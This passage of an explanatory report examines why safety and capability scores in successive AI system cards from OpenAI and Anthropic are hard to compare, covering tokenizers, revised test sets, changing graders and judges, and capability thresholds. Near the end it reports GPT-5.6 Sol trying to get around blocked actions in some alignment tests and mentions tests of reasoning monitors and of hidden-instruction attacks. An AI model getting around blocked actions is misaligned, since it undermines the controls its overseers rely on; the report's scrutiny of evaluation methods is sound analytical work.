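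The text stayed the same, so new or corrected questions cannot explain the change, but OpenAI may not have used the same tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, throughout. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a concern that the figures do not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. Taylor and McCoy explain that different tokenizers produce systematically different perplexities.

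Suppose a model's total loss on a passage is 250. If the old tokenizer divides the passage into 250 tokens, the loss is 1.0 per token. If the new one divides it into 200, the loss is 1.25 per token, although the model predicts the passage equally well. A switch like this in 2024 would have made later models look worse. That would hide some of the progress before 2026 and exaggerate the sevenfold acceleration. It would not explain the steep fall since February 2026 unless the tokenizer changed again. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the problem.

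The models' training data also changed. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, chose to compare models trained on different data using ten simple benchmarks rather than their loss on one fixed text. A model trained on more code will predict code better even if it has improved at nothing else, and critics of OpenAI's graph have pointed out that recent models are trained on more code. OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out text is small. Excluding particular files from training does not exclude similar code from the same company.

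In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov tested part of this objection on 19 open-weights reasoning models. Perplexities on web pages, code and a mixture of other text were strongly correlated, and all three related to the ECI in much the same way. This makes it less likely that OpenAI's curve reflects only a shift towards code, but the evidence is indirect because the study did not include OpenAI's models.

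A bigger limitation is that pretraining loss leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 is far more capable. Ivanov estimates that at the same perplexity, models still gained 6.9 ECI points a year, about half the 13.3 points a year gained by the best open-weights models (the confidence interval for the share is 35 to 75 per cent).

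This helps explain why progress sped up in April 2024 on the ECI but only in February 2026 on OpenAI's loss. The earlier acceleration probably came mostly from reasoning and reinforcement learning, which do not affect a base model's loss. The later one was in pretraining, so the two dates do not conflict.

Loss also has no natural unit of capability. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list four difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges. One is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. No model can predict text perfectly, because people make choices that nothing earlier in the text determines. If the lowest possible loss were 0.5, a fall from 0.8 to 0.7 would remove a third of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.7 to 0.6 would remove half. "Seven times as fast" therefore describes the loss, and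 capability may have sped up by more or less.

In December, Kaplan published a loss curve for Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The two companies' values are hard to compare because their tokenizers and training data differ, so each curve is more useful for following one developer over time. If developers agreed to limits based on loss, they would have a reason to make their models' loss look high. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which could be extremely capable even though its perplexity on any text containing that letter would be infinite.

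## Safety evaluations repeated from one system card to the next

When developers release an AI model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. Successive cards repeat many tests under the same headings, so readers compare the scores to see whether models are getting safer. Since July 2026, OpenAI has cautioned in its cards that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and datasets change.

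### OpenAI's disallowed-content tests

These tests measure how often a model avoids producing content that OpenAI's policies forbid, such as hateful text or advice on committing crimes. OpenAI uses other models to grade the responses. The *o3 and o4-mini System Card* already had a "Standard" and a "Challenging" set of requests, because recent models did very well on the first. In August 2025, the *GPT-5 System Card* described the standard set as too saturated to show small changes in safety. It added a harder set called Production Benchmarks, made of longer conversations that resemble real use.

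The two sets can give different impressions of the same models. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that both open-weight models generally scored within 1 or 2 points of the older o4-mini on the standard set but tended to do significantly better than o4-mini on Production Benchmarks. The standard set had become too easy to show the difference.

OpenAI has since relied on Production Benchmarks, which have also changed. The table compares the GPT-5 card with five later OpenAI cards: *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025), *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), an August update titled *GPT-5.6* (2026), and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

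| Card | Items | Measure | Elicitation | Older models included | Warning about comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | Standard set and Production Benchmarks | Share of responses that are not unsafe | Not specified | o3, GPT-4o | Older models' scores may differ slightly from those at launch |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 13 categories, two of them new | Same | Not specified | Versions of GPT-5 | None |
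| GPT-5.5 (Apr 2026) | 9 categories | Same | Not specified | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 | Slight differences |
| GPT-5.6 (Jul 2026) | Hate and harassment merged, "violence" renamed "gore" | Same | No safeguards outside the model | Recent versions of earlier models | Scores from outside the table generally not comparable |
| GPT-5.6 update (Aug 2026) | 8 categories | Same | Same, at the lowest reasoning setting | Versions of GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 | Same as July |
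| GPT-6 Astra (Sep 2026) | Production Benchmarks | Safe completion rate, which also covers actions | No safeguards outside the model | GPT-5.6 Sol and others | Same as July |

OpenAI does not name the grading model in these sections, so readers cannot tell when it changed. The test items are also private. In *GPT-5.1 system card addendum*, Willison complained of "vanishingly little detail" about what the tests contain beyond the category names.

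GPT-5.1 Thinking appears in both the November and the April results, which makes it possible to see how far the scores moved:

| Category | GPT-5.1 Thinking, November | GPT-5.1 Thinking, April | GPT-5.5, April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 86.0% | 99.0% | 99.3% |
| Violent illicit behaviour | 93.4% | 95.5% | 97.9% |
| Violence | 93.0% | 80.0% | 84.6% |
| Harassment | 74.7% | 70.6% | 82.2% |
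| Hate | 83.9% | 80.8% | 86.8% |
| Extremism | 100% | 100% | 92.5% |

Two of GPT-5.1's scores changed by 13 points between the GPT-5.1 card and the April test, in opposite directions. On violence, GPT-5.5 scored 8.4 points below GPT-5.1's score in the GPT-5.1 card, but 4.6 points above GPT-5.1 when both were given the April test. On nonviolent illicit behaviour, GPT-5.5's lead was 13.3 points over the score in the card, but only 0.3 points on the April test.

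OpenAI does not explain the shifts, but the published scores suggest that it changed the test items. If each conversation counts once, the five violence scores from November are all consistent with a set of 129 conversations, and the four from April with a set of 65. In a set of 65, GPT-5.5's lead on violence amounts to three conversations and could easily be chance.

OpenAI runs the latest version of each older model, which may differ from the one it tested at launch. Backfilling isolates the effect of revising an evaluation only if the older model stays the same.

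OpenAI built Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. As with Humanity's Last Exam, this makes those models look worse than equally safe models that fail in other conversations. Re-running the existing models on the benchmark does not remove the bias.

The Astra card's test of resistance to attacks has the same bias. OpenAI assembled prompts designed to defeat earlier models. GPT-5.6 Sol resisted between 6 and 59 per cent of them, depending on the category, while Astra resisted at least 91 per cent in every category. The size of the gap partly reflects how OpenAI chose the prompts, but Astra is probably much more robust, since it also did better against quite different attackers that OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training.

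When OpenAI rewrites a policy, the construct can change even if the items and the grader's accuracy stay the same. A response counts as unsafe if it breaks the relevant policy, so the same response could pass under one system card and fail under the next.

### Forecasts from real conversations

OpenAI also estimates how often a new model will break its rules in ordinary use. It takes real conversations with an earlier model, has the new model write the last reply again, and uses an automatic grader to label the results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) introduced this as a pilot. The next two cards repeated it, and all three include an estimate for harassment:

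| New model | Source of the conversations | Estimated violations per 100,000 replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | GPT-5.2 Thinking | 47 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4 Thinking | 56 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.5 | 8.6 |

OpenAI made major changes to the procedure between the system cards in the last two rows, where harassment appears to fall by about 85 per cent. When it ran GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol through the new procedure, it found no significant difference in harassment. The only significant changes were more forbidden sexual content and fewer forbidden responses about mental health.

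The new procedure may well be more accurate, but its measurements are not comparable with the April estimates. OpenAI had intended to check its forecasts against what happened after release, and for GPT-5.5 it could no longer do this fairly.

### How marking changes the result

A harder set of items can make a safer model look worse, and a more lenient grader can make a less safe model look better. Suppose a strict grader wrongly fails 5 per cent of safe responses and passes 10 per cent of unsafe ones. A model that responds safely 90 per cent of the time would score 86.5 per cent. The developer then switches to a grader that wrongly fails only 1 per cent of safe responses but passes 40 per cent of unsafe ones. A new model that responds safely only 85 per cent of the time would have a published score of about 90 per cent, higher than that of the safer model before it.

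HealthBench is a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI uses to measure the quality and safety of medical answers. A grader checks each answer against a list of criteria, so long answers have more chances to earn points. In April 2026 OpenAI began deducting 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adding points for shorter answers. It also updated its software for the test and recalculated older models' scores.

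GPT-5.4 scored 62.6 per cent in its own card in March, and 54.0 when its score was recalculated under the new length rule. GPT-5.5 scored 56.5 in April, which is 2.5 points above the recalculated score but about 6 points below the one published in March. Of the five models in the April table, GPT-5.1 had the highest score before the length adjustment, 64.2, and the lowest after it, 50.9, because its answers averaged 4,222 characters. The old rule rewarded covering as many relevant points as possible, and the new one also rewards brevity. Shorter answers may serve patients better, but the two rules measure somewhat different things.

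Graders also make mistakes, and developers look harder for some than for others. GPT-5.5 scored 7.5 points lower than GPT-5.4 on hate. OpenAI investigated and found that the grader had penalised translating offensive text, which the company's policies allow. OpenAI was right to report this, but a developer who investigates only disappointing scores will miss the errors that raised other scores.

### Anthropic's harmful-request tests and behavioural audit

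Anthropic's system cards report how often its Claude models respond harmlessly to dangerous requests, whether made in a single message or over a longer conversation. The table covers four releases. The first row comes from *Section 8*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, and the others come from the cards for Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1.

| Model | Tests | Compared with | Result |
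|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | One category added, one split in two, two merged | Opus 4.6 | 1.4 points worse on single messages |
| Sonnet 5 | Longer conversations about tracking and surveillance updated | Sonnet 4.6 | Similar |
| Opus 5 | Single messages and longer conversations | Opus 4.8 | Similar |
| Mythos 5.1 | Single messages and longer conversations, also tested on claude.ai | Mythos 5 and other recent models | Somewhat worse on single messages, similar in longer conversations |

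Mythos Preview gave harmless responses 97.84 per cent of the time, compared with about 99.2 per cent for Opus 4.6, so the share of harmful responses nearly tripled. This increase may not reflect a change in the model's behaviour if the two figures cover different categories. If the new category, illegal and controlled substances, made up a tenth of the requests, a failure rate of about 15 per cent in that category alone could account for the whole difference.

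Comparing each model only with its predecessor can also hide a slow decline. If each of five successive models is 1 point worse than the one before, every card may truthfully describe the difference as too small to matter, even though the fifth model is 5 points worse than the original model. Testing the same old model alongside every new release would reveal the decline.

Elicitation also affects these scores. Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on claude.ai, where Anthropic adds safety instructions to every conversation. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* describes a similar case: Opus 4.8 had problems with mental health conversations mainly when it ran without such instructions. Anthropic reduced these problems on claude.ai by strengthening the instructions. Scores measured with the instructions therefore do not belong in the same series as scores measured without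 them.

Another result from the Opus 4.8 card shows how a test can come to measure something different without being revised. On a standard bias test, the share of answerable questions that Claude models got right fell from 88 to 81 to 72 per cent over recent versions. Opus 4.8's bias scores were still close to zero, and when it got one of these questions wrong, it almost always answered that the matter could not be determined. Accuracy on these questions now mostly measures how willing the models are to commit to an answer.

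Anthropic's automated behavioural audit is harder to keep constant. The heading has appeared since at least 2025, in the cards for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes a version with about 1,150 written scenarios and 2,300 sessions for each model. An investigator model plays the user, invents tool results, and can restart a conversation to try another approach. A separate judge model scores each session on about 30 qualities.

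Only the scenarios in this test are fixed, because the investigator reacts to what the model does. A better investigator will probably find more bad behaviour in the same model. If Anthropic upgraded the investigator along with Claude, a safer Claude could get a worse score. Replacing the judge could shift the scores either way.

### Replacing a model used as a judge

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, October 2026) tested what happens when a newer version of a model takes over the judging. Old and new versions of three open models scored the same machine-learning research proposals with the same instructions. Two of the three new versions were more lenient on average than the old ones, although many developers expect newer judges to be stricter. The table gives the results for proposals outside a small test set, in standard deviations (SD).

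| Replacement | Change in average score | Share of the top 30% that changed | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 SD more lenient | 37% | Shifted scale |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 SD stricter (not significant) | 39% | Reweighted criteria |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 SD more lenient | 59% | Lost resolution |

Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an item as

score = g(w · z + b)

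where z contains the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w is the weight it gives each one, b makes it generally strict or lenient, and g turns the total into a score. A new version can change any of the last three:

- A change in b shifts the scale. The order of the items stays the same, so evaluators can correct the scores with a conversion based on items that both judges have scored.
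- A change in w reweights the criteria. Two items with the same old score can now get different scores, so no conversion can recover the new order. Evaluators have to score the old items again or keep the old judge.
- If g becomes too flat, the judge loses resolution and gives good and bad items nearly the same score. Evaluators should not use it for that task.

Real replacements can combine these changes. The Qwen replacement was mainly a shift, but a straight-line conversion explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how individual proposals' scores changed. Gemma's scores changed little on average, but the new version was 0.80 SD stricter on the proposals that human reviewers had rated worst and 0.43 SD more lenient on those they had rated best.

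The new Mistral judge gave 93 per cent of the 300 proposals the same score, so only about 21 had any other score. At least 69 of the 90 places in the top 30 per cent therefore went to proposals with that same score. Picking 90 proposals at random would replace 70 per cent of the old top group on average, not much more than the 59 per cent replaced when the judge was switched. The old Mistral judge was also unreliable, and the switch changed only 14 percentage points more of the top group than running the same version twice did.

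This failure would be easy to miss because the new Mistral judge still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it also found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It went wrong when it turned its assessment into a number. The same version worked normally on code reviews, and rewording the instructions partly fixed the problem with proposals, so a judge needs testing on the task and instructions it will be used with.

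Zhang and Yang propose doing this with about 200 calls to the judge on a varied set of items. They tried it on a switch from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 and correctly found that the newer judge was stricter, but the small test understated the effect. Results changed between pass and fail for 12.5 per cent of the test items, compared with 33 per cent of the larger pool. Adjusting the scores reduced the 33 per cent to 19 per cent.

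The study covered few replacements and no safety tests, so its percentages may not apply to system cards. The pass-mark result is still relevant, because OpenAI's graders label each response safe or unsafe. A slightly stricter grader changes only borderline decisions, but deliberately difficult conversations probably produce many of them. A developer can measure the effect by regrading old responses, as with τ²-bench.

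### Thresholds that keep their labels

Developers also use tests to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level at which they require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's thresholds include High, the cybersecurity rating it gave GPT-5.6 in July 2026, and Critical, the rating it gave GPT-6 Astra that September. OpenAI can replace the tests and keep the Critical label because it describes that level in words, as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

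Suppose a developer treats a model as below a threshold if it solves fewer than half of a set of tasks. Model A solves 40 per cent and stays below. Model B would solve 70 per cent, but the developer decides the tasks are too easy and switches to harder ones, of which B solves 30 per cent. The developer labels both models "below threshold", although B is much more capable. B's label may still be correct if the new tasks are closer to the danger the threshold describes. But a reader who sees only the labels would not know that B would have crossed the threshold on the old tasks.

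Anthropic's CB-2 threshold concerns whether a model could replace rare expertise in chemical or biological weapons. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the company judged that Mythos 5.1 falls short of it. Such judgements get harder as models saturate the tests, because a saturated test can't show how far beyond the basic skills a model can go.

In *Claude Opus 4.8*, Mowshowitz worries that models have saturated many of the tests behind these decisions. He also warns against excusing a model from precautions because a more dangerous one exists. That would replace a fixed standard with a comparison that would become easier to pass with every more capable release.

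Developers can also change labels out of caution. OpenAI treated GPT-5 as High in biology and chemistry without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. A list of models rated High therefore includes some that demonstrated this ability and some for which OpenAI could not rule it out.

### A fixed protocol for open models

*The Moving Target* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a series in which the test stays the same. Its July 2026 audit ran 12 open models, three generations each of Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma, on the same 200 questions from each of five benchmarks covering truthfulness, bias and safety. The prompts, settings and scoring rules were also the same for every model.

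Scores rose or fell by an average of 8.0 points from one model generation to the next. Under a simplified statistical model, chance alone would have produced changes of about 2.2 points. Almost half of the changes (47.5 per cent) were declines, so newer models were not reliably better. Gemma's score on a bias test rose from 30.3 to 65.0 per cent in one generation, while Qwen's score on a truthfulness test fell from 51.3 to 24.7 per cent.

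Revised questions or a new grader cannot explain these changes, but the models' truthfulness and bias may not have changed by the same amounts. Fan and colleagues limited every answer to 64 tokens, and one of their three prompts asked for an explanation before the answer. A model that writes long explanations could reach the limit before choosing an option. A fixed protocol can therefore suit some model generations better than others, which may have contributed to Qwen's large fall.

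The audit also used modified versions of four of the five benchmarks and only fairly small models, so its scores do not describe these families' performance on the usual tests. Fan and colleagues did not keep the individual answers, so nobody can re-mark them under a better rule. Their main advice, which is modest and well supported, is that a safety score applies to one version of a model and evaluators should measure it again for the next.

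### The developers' case for updating

One reason to replace a test is saturation. In September 2026, OpenAI retired two tests of whether models follow instructions hidden in outside material, such as web pages and emails, because its recent models' scores were so close to perfect. Another reason is that threats change, which is why Anthropic updates its longer test conversations. A test based on the misuse seen in 2024 might miss what people now try to do with AI agents.

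Developers also replace test items because published ones leak. Keeping items private does not fully solve this, because developers may train their models on similar material. In the GPT-5.4 card, OpenAI acknowledged that two attack tests came from the same data it had used for training, so they could not measure how well the model would resist new attacks. For Astra's test of known attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker that it had not used to generate training data.

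Some tests also turn out to be faulty. GPT-5.4 appeared to do worse on two tests of whether a monitor can spot bad behaviour from a model's written reasoning. OpenAI found that the monitor and the answer grader often applied different standards, and dropped both tests until it could fix them.

These are good reasons to change a test, but a developer can still show how the change affected results. Less than three weeks after Astra's system card came out, OpenAI revised several alignment tests, ran both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol on the new versions, and published the results in the same card. The share of cases in which Sol tried to get around a blocked action rose from 5 to 7.3 per cent, while Astra made no attempts on either version. Only Sol's results give a rough idea of how much the revision mattered, because a model that never fails, as Astra never did here, gets the same score on an easy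 test as on a slightly harder one.

OpenAI has also kept the original HealthBench in its cards alongside HealthBench Professional, a newer test for clinical use, although it thinks the original no longer separates the best models well. Astra leads GPT-5.6 Sol by 4.2 points on the newer test but by only 1.3 on the original. Reporting both lets readers keep tracking scores on the original test while seeing more clearly how the latest models differ.
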